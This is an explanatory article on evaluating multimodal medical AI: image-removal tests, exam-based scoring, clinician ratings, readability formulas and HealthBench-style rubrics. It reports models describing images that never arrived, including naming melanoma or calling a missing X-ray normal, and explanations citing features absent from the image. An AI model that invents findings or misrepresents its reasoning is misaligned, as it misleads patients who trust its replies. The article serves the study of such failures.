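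B-Clean also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models used in the filtering. One of these models would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, because the filter deleted every question it had answered correctly without the images. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. On many of them, it may have repeated an answer based on the text alone. A newer model that took no part in the filtering wouldn't have this disadvantage, so its score on the same questions would not be comparable. Asadi and colleagues also warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

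### Changing the picture or the options

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) combined image removal with other changes to the questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*. They ran six stress tests on up to six models, mainly with image questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short case description and one or more images. Several tests used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of these ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The table gives GPT-5's results on five of the six tests.

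| Change to the questions | Number of questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, image judged essential | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
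| All four wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Without images, GPT-5 correctly answered 37.7% of the questions that supposedly need them, while guessing would score 20%. Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions, and the model's accuracy without the image fell steadily to exactly 20%. The question and the correct answer had not changed, so the useful clue must have been in the original set of options. The model may have seen that set in training, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one. With the image, the same replacements made the questions easier, because an option such as a skin disease is easy to rule out when the picture is an X-ray.

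The evidence from reordering is weaker. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop from 37.7% to 32.0% as a sign that models rely on answer position, but attribute the rise from 66.3% to 70.9% partly to chance. The two changes are similar in size, ten and eight questions out of 175, so chance could explain either. One of the five models, o4-mini, had the same score without images before and after reordering.

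Swapping the image comes closest to testing whether a model uses it. Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depend on specific visual features and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

What the fall in GPT-5's score means depends on which answer counted as correct after the swap. If the new answer counted, GPT-5 followed the new picture about half the time. If the original answer counted, as a later version of the paper suggests, GPT-5 kept that answer about half the time although the picture no longer supported it, and the fall shows that swapping the picture changed many of its other answers. Either way, GPT-5 failed to follow the new picture in roughly half of the cases.

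GPT-4o's score rose slightly after the pictures were swapped, from 36.7% to 41.7%. This could mean either that it handled both sets about equally well or that the swap barely affected its answers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. With only 40 questions, each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

Paired questions test much the same thing without new pictures, which makes the design easy to reuse. ProbMed, a test that Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs a question about something in the image with one about a feature that isn't there. For the mole, the pair might be "Is there a nearly black patch?" and "Is there a blue patch?" A model that says "yes" to everything gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets both right only 25% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, both now old models, did worse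 than random guessing on the more specialized diagnostic questions.

Another check is to reword the question but keep the same image. If the meaning is the same but the answer flips from "yes" to "no", the wording has influenced the answer. The PSF-Med leaderboard applies this method to chest X-rays and includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It uses the 500 hardest questions, so its flip rates don't represent those for ordinary questions. A low flip rate doesn't by itself show that a model used the image, because a model that ignores the X-ray and always answers "no" will never flip.

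A model's written reasoning also can't establish whether it used the image. Gu and colleagues checked explanations by hand and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start, and its later steps reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on about 100 sampled questions for every model except o4-mini. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with images and those they wrote without them.

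### What each benchmark demands

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by 13 points on the *NEJM* questions but by less than four on the *JAMA* ones, although its scores with images were similar on both sets. To explain such differences, Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians score widely used benchmarks from one to three on ten features, and used the median score for each feature. Five features concern reasoning, such as the number of steps and the need for a patient's history. The other five concern images, such as how much detail a reader must see and whether the text alone is enough.

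The NEJM questions scored high on both reasoning and visual demands. The *JAMA* questions require substantial reasoning, but the clinicians judged most of them answerable from the text, which fits the small drop. VQA-RAD and two other sets depend on the image but need little inference, while OmniMedVQA scored low on both. GPT-5 got 87.4% on OmniMedVQA and 67.9% on VQA-RAD, so averaging the two would combine an easy test with one that has heavier visual demands. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by the kind of demand and choosing benchmarks that match the intended use. The *JAMA* questions would be a poor choice for testing a model meant to answer patients who send a photograph with a short message.

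The clinicians' profile is limited because it records whether a person, rather than a model, would need the image. The 175 NEJM questions had passed that check, but GPT-5 still answered more than a third of them without images. Developers therefore need to test models with the images removed as well as ask experts.

Gu and colleagues also combined five of their stress tests into a single robustness score, which is harder to interpret than the separate results. One part lowers a model's score if it loses accuracy when the *JAMA* and NEJM images are removed, and another lowers it if the model stays above chance when an essential image is removed. A model that depended on images would do badly on the first part and well on the second, both because its accuracy falls without them.

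### Refusals and photographs that never arrive

GPT-4o had the lowest score on the 175 NEJM questions without images, with six correct answers (3.4%), because it usually refused to answer. The later version of the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy as about 40% when refusals are left out, which implies that it answered only about 15 questions and got about nine wrong. GPT-5 got 66 right, so as many as 109 of its answers may have been wrong. GPT-5 scored far higher, but GPT-4o's behaviour is much safer for a patient whose image is missing.

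The instructions push models towards answering. Gu and colleagues told them to reply only with an option, and Asadi and colleagues wrote "You MUST select exactly one answer" for the MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA questions. A model that follows these instructions will answer with or without the image, so its accuracy can't show how readily it would invent a finding for a patient. Gu and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which is arguably the right choice when the image is missing. GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which is about the rise that guessing among four real options instead of five would produce. This suggests that GPT-5 mostly ruled out "Unknown".

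When the image is removed, evaluators could report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. This would distinguish a model that recognizes that the image is missing from one that is bad at the task. They would also need to score refusals when the image is present, because a model that always refuses is not useful.

In practice, an upload can fail, or an app can lose an image before it reaches the model. Asadi and colleagues simulated this by telling Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, attaching nothing, and asking it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five image types, including a photograph of a skin mole. Gemini often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often than it did either one. Its frequent answers included melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, and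 a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

If the woman's photograph of her mole failed to upload and the model described a melanoma anyway, she would be frightened but would at least go to a doctor. If it described a harmless mole, she could decide to wait until after her month abroad. GPT-5 made this second kind of error when it reported a missing chest X-ray as normal. The woman would be unlikely to notice either false description, because she expects the reply to describe a mole and it does.

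Developers can reduce the risk outside the model, for example by having an app check that a readable image has arrived before it passes on the question. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart-imaging models, in which a controlling program compared each model's answers with and without the image. If the two hardly differed, this suggested that the model had not used the image. Together with checks on reworded questions, this comparison reduced the combined system's mirage rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy.

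## What do knowledge examinations measure?

An examination board can't ask candidates everything a doctor should know, so it asks a sample of questions and infers from the answers how much of the rest they know. Researchers make a similar inference when they give a model a licensing or specialist exam. But examiners also rely on prior knowledge about their candidates that doesn't apply to a model.

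### From examination paper to score

Most of these tests reuse questions from past examinations. For *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) downloaded three years of Japan's specialist examination in diagnostic radiology and kept only the questions with images. There is no official answer key, so at least three board-certified radiologists determined each answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the radiologists disagreed. The remaining 233 questions are probably clearer than those in the full examination, since experts are most likely to disagree on ambiguous questions.

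Poland's examination centre publishes its answers. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) collected 286 image questions from the centre's specialist examinations of 2023 to 2026, along with 480 text-only questions for comparison. They left out questions that the centre had marked as invalid or outdated.

The instructions usually require the model to choose an answer. Hirano and colleagues told each model that it was a radiologist about to sit the examination, and asked for a brief explanation and a choice even if the model was unsure. Pokrywka and colleagues asked for one letter and no explanation, and neither study gave credit for "I don't know".

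Studies calculate accuracy in different ways. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models* (Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) asked each question three times and averaged the results. *Performance of multimodal large language models* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) also asked three times but gave credit only if all three answers were right. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, independently of the others, it would score 80% under the first rule and 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) under the second. Real models answer repeated questions more consistently than this, so the actual difference would be smaller.

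### What a pass mark assumes

The pass mark in the written Polish examination is 60%, and candidates who pass with less than 70% must also take an oral examination. The doctors and dentists who take it are already licensed and have completed specialist training, including clinical practice and a required set of procedures. Japan's radiology candidates need at least five years of training. Supervisors have therefore had years to notice whether a candidate examines patients properly or asks for help when unsure, so the written paper doesn't need to test those things.

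Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored just over 60% on both the text and the image questions that Pokrywka and colleagues could compare with human results. A person with those marks would have shown enough knowledge to complete a long period of training. A model has no such training record, so Gemma's marks are evidence only of knowledge. Pokrywka and colleagues warn against describing a model that does well on such questions as equivalent to a clinician.

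Test-takers with the same total score can also have different abilities. Human candidates found the Polish text and image questions about equally hard, averaging 69.8% on text and 70.1% on images. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, scored 86.7% on text and 77.8% on images. It beat the human average on both, but a combined score would overstate how well it handles images.

The subjects that are difficult for models may also differ from those that are difficult for people. Murakami and colleagues ranked ten subjects in Japan's examination for clinical laboratory technicians by human candidates' scores and by each model's scores. The correlation between the human and GPT-5 rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten subjects are too few to establish whether this difference is real, but examiners can't assume that a model with a high total score will also do well in the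 subjects most candidates find easy.

### How much of the score comes from the images?

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the Japanese radiology study, answering 72% of the questions correctly with images and 67% without. That difference of 12 questions could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 59% to 70%, which is unlikely to be chance alone. GPT-4.5 also gained significantly, but the other five models didn't. In the text-only test, the models were told that they would get no images. Asadi and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 this lowered its scores, so the text-only figures here may be too low.

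Hirano and colleagues also had two radiologists rate the written reasoning of four models on 92 questions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their median ratings were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 4 and 4.5 for o3. Both gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a median of 3 and GPT-4 Turbo a median of 2. One case involved a man in his thirties who had briefly lost the ability to speak normally. Gemini and o3 both identified a brain tumour that barely took up contrast dye and contained small calcium deposits, and correctly chose oligodendroglioma. GPT-4 Turbo put the tumour on the wrong side of the brain and chose lymphoma.

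These ratings add information that the chosen answers alone don't give. Gemini was rated slightly higher than o3 on reasoning despite its slightly lower accuracy. But the ratings aren't independent of accuracy, because one of the raters had helped to set the answer key for the same 92 questions and may have rated an explanation more harshly when it led to a wrong answer.

Some examination questions can be answered from their wording alone. Pokrywka and colleagues give an example in which the candidate sees a head scan and must pick the false statement about the injury from five options. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, and the fifth describes bleeding from veins beneath that covering. Anyone who knows the two conditions can pick the odd one out without looking at the scan. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the answer options from the text questions,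 it chose correctly 42.9% of the time, about twice the 20% expected by chance.

They then sorted the image questions by how much each one depends on its picture. In 140 of them, the text contains almost no clinical information. The table shows accuracy on these questions and on the other 146, where the text contains more.

| Model | Text contributes, without image | Text contributes, with image | Image dominates, without image | Image dominates, with image |
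|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 82.2% | 83.6% | 42.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 80.8% | 84.3% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 45.0% | 52.1% |

Images barely changed the results on questions with informative text. On questions that relied mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly benefited from seeing it, while Qwen3.5 gained only seven points. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these image-reliant questions by 11 points without the image, but by less than two with it. The extra reasoning mostly helped it work out answers from the text and options.

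Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that models underuse visual evidence. They base this partly on the finding that removing the question hurt accuracy more than removing the image. That comparison is weak, since a model without the question doesn't know what to look for. The comparison with human candidates is better evidence, because the candidates found the text and image questions equally hard.

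Newer models show a similar gap in radiology. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 298 Chinese and English questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.0% on text questions and 85.9% on image questions, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.0% and 71.7%. Two radiologists also checked the models' explanations of the image questions. Every model named the type of scan and the part of the body almost perfectly, but Gemini 3 Pro identified the abnormality in only 88.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 76.8%, so getting the scan type and body part right is poor evidence that a model has found what is wrong.

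GPT-5.2 scored 89.9% on the English questions and 68.1% on the Chinese ones. Language may not fully explain the gap, because the Chinese questions came from examinations for senior specialists, while most of the English ones came from public teaching collections, which may be easier or more familiar to the model.

Lu and colleagues gave the models the least help from the question text. They took 208 image questions from the first two years of an Australian medical degree, deleted all unnecessary clinical context and told the models to use only the image. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%. More than half of the questions had no answer options, so ChatGPT's score is stronger evidence of image reading than o3's similar score in Japan. Lu and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because doctors normally know something about the patient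 whose scan they are reading.

### How much can 106 questions show?

The American College of Radiology sets an annual examination for trainees. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on 106 questions from the 2022 examination.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Written questions (42) | Image questions (64) |
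|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 76.4% | 67.5–83.5% | 95.2% | 64.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 77 | 72.6% | 63.5–80.2% | 90.5% | 60.9% |
| Bing Copilot GPT-5 | 70 | 66.0% | 56.6–74.4% | 88.1% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 66.0% | 56.6–74.4% | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 65.1% | 55.6–73.5% | 92.9% | 46.9% |

It would be easy to read the table as a ranking. But the examiners could have chosen 106 other questions, and each model would then have scored a little higher or lower. A confidence interval shows how large that uncertainty is. For an accuracy p on n questions, the approximate margin on either side is:

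margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 1.96 × √(0.764 × 0.236 / 106), or about 8 percentage points, so its interval runs from roughly 68% to 85%. Huang and colleagues used the Wilson method, which works better for small samples and moves the interval slightly towards 50%. If examiners drew many sets of 106 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool of possible questions.

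The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With 1,000 questions, Gemini's margin would be under 3 percentage points. Gemini answered all ten nuclear medicine questions correctly, but with so few questions, the confidence interval for that score runs from 72% to 100%.

The intervals in the table overlap, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two models differ. Because all five models answered the same questions, a test that compares them question by question can detect smaller differences. Huang and colleagues ran such a test, Cochran's Q, and obtained a p-value of 0.281, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 28% of the time if the five models were equally good. This doesn't prove that the models are equally good, since 106 questions are too few to detect a modest difference reliably.

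The same small examination is enough to show a large difference between written and image questions. The models averaged 91% on written questions and 55% on image questions. Even for Gemini, the best model on images, the intervals for the two kinds of question are far apart. All five models scored higher overall than the averages an earlier study reported for trainees in their second and third years after medical school, which were 52.8% and 61.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so despite getting more than half of the image questions wrong.

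A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key or the effect of different instructions, and it would be just as narrow if the model had seen the questions during training.

### Leaked questions and ceilings

Many past exam papers are on the internet, so their questions may have leaked into the models' training data. In *Performance of foundation models vs physicians in textual and multimodal ophthalmological questions*, Rocha, Chong and colleagues used questions from an offline textbook, which makes leakage less likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched expert eye doctors on text questions, while the best model on image questions, GPT-4o, scored 57.5% against the experts' 70% to 85%. These models are now old, but weaker performance on image questions is a familiar pattern.

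Newer questions allow a more direct check for memorized answers. Murakami and colleagues compared scores on 800 questions from 2020 to 2023 with scores on 200 questions from 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 91.5%. The confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 1.2, so memorization can't explain most of GPT-5's score but might account for a few points. The 2025 questions may also have been easier, since Neva-22B, the weakest model, scored eight points higher on them. That could hide some of the effect of leaked questions.

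Pokrywka and colleagues checked for memorization by asking models to pick the original question from among reworded copies. They judged the leakage negligible. But they tested only one model from each family, and for OpenAI they chose the small GPT-5.4 nano instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest scores.

Writing new questions avoids testing models on questions they saw in training, at least for a while. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Prem, Kuppa and colleagues had six leading models of late 2025 write text-only examination questions and vote on which were valid, then kept 50 from each model. A search of more than 200,000 public items found no copies or near-copies. All six models then answered all 300 questions and scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, with no significant difference between them.

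Scores this high are close to a ceiling, where an examination can no longer separate the candidates. The researchers estimated that 300 questions could reliably detect only a spread of about nine points, and the models were six points apart. The questions that models still get wrong may also be the ones whose medical accuracy is doubtful. The six models averaged 98.3% on the 79 questions that all of them had given top marks for medical accuracy. That figure is partly circular, because most of the models were more likely to give top marks to questions they answered correctly.

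Physicians scored 85.6% on a sample of 90 of these questions, so the models already score in the same range as physicians. Developers can learn little more about the best models from text questions like these, but they can still learn more from image questions.

### Changing the answer options

A model may also recognize the right answer without working through the case. To test this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in 100 text questions from MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions, leaving 68 in which this was the right choice. The patient's history stayed the same, so Bedi and colleagues expected a model that reasons through the case to do equally well on both versions.

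| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

All six models did worse, and the drops are too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, dropped the least. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models depend on familiar answer patterns.

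Another possible explanation is that the altered questions are harder, because a model has to be confident enough to reject all the other options, including treatments that are reasonable but not ideal, rather than just find the best one. People might find that harder too, but the study has no human comparison. It also has no altered questions in which "None of the other answers" is wrong, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that these models' scores depend heavily on the options, but it can't establish how much of the original score came from reasoning.

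The effect also appears in newer models and larger samples. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on text questions from a collection of more than 38,000. They used the same substitution where it fitted, and in other questions they removed the options or asked the model to list every correct statement. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones.

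Part of that loss comes from stricter marking. A model that guesses has a 20% chance of being right when there are five options, but only about a 7% chance when it must name the exact set of true statements out of four, because there are 15 possible answers. A model judge marked the answers to the open questions, and its agreement with medical experts was substantial but far from complete. Lasik and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the instructions had distorted scores on the ordinary questions, because it included a sample answer to show the format and models tended to choose the letter in the sample.

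### What a low score rules out

Examinations are still worth running despite these weaknesses, partly because they cost very little. In the study by Prem and colleagues, a model could answer all 300 questions for between $0.19 and $9.27. A developer can therefore repeat an examination after every change to a model, which would be impractical if specialists had to read the answers.

Examinations also show where knowledge is missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, passed the Japanese laboratory examination with 69.4% overall but scored below 50% in clinical physiology and public health in several sessions. GPT-5.2 scored low on the Chinese radiology questions, and a hospital in China would want to find out why before relying on the model's English-language results.

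A low score is more informative than a high one. Leaked questions, poorly written wrong options and other shortcuts can help a model pass, but most of them only raise scores, so a model that fails despite them probably lacks the knowledge. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.0% on the laboratory examination, below the 60% pass mark, even though it was given the answer options. If a model can't pick urgent referral from a list of five next steps for a changing mole, there is little reason to expect it to recommend a referral unprompted.

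The evaluator has to check that a low score reflects a lack of ability. Neva-22B scored 29.6% on the same examination, but it often returned blank or wrongly formatted answers, so its score may understate its knowledge. A low score also rules out a model only for the kind of task it failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got fewer than half of the medical-school image questions right, under a rule that required three correct answers in a row, but it scored 93% on the written radiology questions. Those results are a good reason not to rely on it to read an unexplained scan, but not a reason to reject it for radiology questions without images.

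## How are explanations and advice for patients scored?

There are many good ways to tell a patient with a mole that she needs to see a doctor, so a program can't easily mark such advice against an answer key as it can an examination. Researchers instead score the answers using clinicians' ratings, a checklist designed for health leaflets, a readability formula, or a model that grades them against a rubric.

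### Ratings by clinicians

In the simplest method, clinicians read the answers without knowing which model wrote them and rate each one on a short scale. Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026) used this method in *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*. In December 2025 they gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 the histories and photographs of 15 past cases of children's rashes from their hospital. Each model answered once per case, giving the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the immediate management.

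Three paediatricians rated all 45 answers for usefulness and safety. On their five-point scale, 1 meant dangerous or clearly incorrect advice, 3 meant partly correct advice that lacked important direction or safety information, and 5 meant fully correct and safe advice. Of the 135 ratings, 111 (82.2%) were 4 or 5, and none was 1.

The models did less well at naming the disease. GPT-5.1 listed the documented diagnosis first in 9 of the 15 cases, Gemini 3 in 12 and Grok 4.1 in 13. Lahut and colleagues warn that the answers may still have contained safety-relevant errors even though none was rated 1, because an answer with the wrong diagnosis could get a higher rating.

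By the study's own figures, some answers that put the wrong diagnosis first were still rated well. There were eleven such answers, and three raters gave them 33 ratings in all. Only 24 ratings in the whole study were below 4, so at least nine of these 33 were a 4 or 5, which stand for generally or fully correct advice.

The raters may have had good reasons, since an answer that lists the right disease second and recommends the right tests can still help a doctor, and the models were told they were helping a paediatric resident. A parent would have more trouble using the same answer, so the 82.2% can't be applied to advice for families. The raters had also helped to treat these children and knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced their ratings. The average doesn't show that all three models missed a case of variegate porphyria, an inherited disorder that can make skin blister in sunlight,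 for which their answers averaged 2 out of 5.

Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, tested text-only answers meant for patients. They collected 238 questions about emergency care from websites and chose 15. In March 2025 they put each of these once to ChatGPT (listed as version 3.5), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Eight clinicians picked ChatGPT's answer as the best of the three 60% of the time. They rated its answers excellent 35% of the time and unsatisfactory 2% of the time.

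Both studies asked each question only once, which keeps the clinicians' work manageable but misses occasional errors. If a model leaves out a warning sign in one reply out of ten, there is a 90% chance that a single reply won't reveal the problem. Neither study included follow-up messages, so they don't show how a model would use further information from the patient. Gerhardinger and colleagues also instructed the models to use plain language and include clinical warning signs. A worried patient is unlikely to ask for these, so the models may have given better answers than they would in ordinary use.

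### When raters disagree

The emergency-care clinicians also judged whether the answers were complete, empathetic, clear and of suitable length. They approved of the clarity in 79% of ratings but did not agree on which answers were clearer. Gerhardinger and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means that the raters gave the same scores and a value near 0 means that their scores can't reliably distinguish one answer from another. The values for the four qualities ranged from −0.18 to 0.05.

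The design may explain part of this. The clinicians gave a single clarity rating to all three models' answers to each question, so a clear answer and a muddled one could cancel out and leave little difference between questions. The 79% is still evidence that these eight people generally liked what they read, but it can't be used to compare questions or models.

Lahut and colleagues found much better agreement. The intraclass correlation for information-quality scores was 0.96, and the three paediatricians gave identical safety ratings to 27 of the 45 answers. They had practised on five sample answers and had a written description for every point on the scale. The answers also ranged from excellent to badly wrong, which makes it easier for raters to rank them the same way. High agreement shows that a panel applied its scale consistently, but all its members can overlook the same problem.

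### Checklists made for leaflets

DISCERN, a checklist that British researchers published in the late 1990s, has 16 questions about written information on treatment choices. A health professional or lay reader scores each question from 1 to 5. The questions cover, for example, whether the text has clear aims, names its sources, describes the benefits and risks of each treatment and explains what happens without treatment. The last question is an overall rating.

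A high DISCERN score means that a text looks like a balanced, well-sourced account of the options. Raters don't have to check the facts, so a leaflet with the wrong dose can still score well. DISCERN also suits some replies poorly. "Please ring your GP this week, before you travel" would lose points for naming no sources or treatments, though the woman with the mole doesn't need those first.

Researchers often adapt the checklist, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Lahut and colleagues used five items, with a maximum total of 25 points, and rewrote them for advice to clinicians. One item is whether the answer follows current paediatric standards, so their version does cover correctness. Even so, 112 of the 135 totals were 20 or more, and at least ten of these were for answers that put the wrong diagnosis first, by the same subtraction as before.

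The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, comes closer to measuring what a patient needs from a chatbot. Its version for printed material has 17 items on whether people can understand the text and seven on whether they can act on it. A rater marks each item "agree", "disagree" or, for some items, "not applicable". Each set of items gets its own score, which is the percentage of applicable items marked "agree".

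One PEMAT item awards a point if the material identifies at least one action the reader can take. "Ring your GP this week" and "Rub steroid cream on the mole twice a day" would both earn that point, so a high PEMAT score doesn't show whether the action is the right one. The score is also a rater's estimate of what readers will understand, which can be checked only by asking readers.

### Readability formulas

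Readability formulas need no rater at all. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which researchers developed in the 1970s for US Navy manuals, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "Your mole has changed, so please see a doctor this week" has 11 words and 12 syllables. Its reading grade level is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × (12 / 11) − 15.59, or 1.6, so a seven-year-old should be able to read it. The table compares it with a technical version and a false one.

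| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your mole has changed, so please see a doctor this week. | 11 | 12 | 1.6 |
| This pigmented lesion needs urgent dermatological assessment. | 7 | 18 | 17.5 |
| Your mole has changed, so it is safe to wait a year. | 12 | 12 | 0.9 |

The formula correctly separates the first two sentences. A grade of 17.5 is beyond a four-year university degree, while American guidance on patient materials commonly recommends about sixth grade. But the false and dangerous sentence gets the lowest grade of the three, because all its words have one syllable. The formula also can't detect a confusing order of ideas or a short word that the reader doesn't know.

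A readability target can work against safety, because deleting warnings can improve an answer's readability score. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, compared the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash with three versions they had adapted to answer questions after surgery. Three clinical experts judged 68% of the standard model's answers accurate, against 91% to 97% for the adapted versions. The adapted versions had an advantage in this comparison, because only they had instructions on safety and on when to refer a question elsewhere. Their answers scored as harder to read on readability formulas, and an analysis of 100 routine questions suggested that standard safety text caused part of the difference.

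In the rash study, readability had almost no relationship with the paediatricians' ratings, with every correlation between -0.1 and 0.1. An easy reading grade therefore can't replace a clinical rating. Because the answers were for doctors, the result doesn't show that reading level is unimportant to patients.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric can list the facts and actions that a good reply to a particular patient should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations with patients or health professionals, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese test with HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies.

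Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the reply should do, and negative points penalize something it should not. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides only whether the reply meets it. A program then calculates the score:

score = points earned / total positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for referring her to her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that earns all the points and no penalties scores 22/22, or 100%. Inventing clinical information would lower that to 14/22, or 64%.

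A reply can earn a high total score despite a dangerous omission. The rubric below, for the woman with the mole, is invented but uses HealthBench's scoring rule. The long reply is informative and kind but never tells her to have the mole examined before her month abroad. The short reply gives that advice and little else.

| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have the mole examined before she travels | 10 | 0 | 10 |
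| Mentions the two colours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says that a photograph can't settle the diagnosis | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains what doctors look for in a mole | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives advice on sun protection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains how to photograph the mole to track changes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses plain words | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acknowledges her worry | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **30 (75%)** | **14 (35%)** |

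The long reply, which could delay a cancer diagnosis, scores more than twice as much as the reply that gets the patient to a doctor. A 10-point penalty for leaving out the examination would lower the long reply's score to 20/40, or 50%, which is still the higher of the two.

Penalties can give unsafe answers low scores when they are large compared with the rest of the rubric. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give contrasting examples from tests of their company's medical assistant. When a clinician asked about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen was falling, the assistant didn't recommend emergency care early and clearly. It lost 5 points for that, earned 5 for relevance and scored 50%. In a case of uncontrolled bleeding, it also failed to tell the user to call for help. That rubric had both a 10-point penalty and a 10-point reward, and the assistant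 scored −3 points out of 25.

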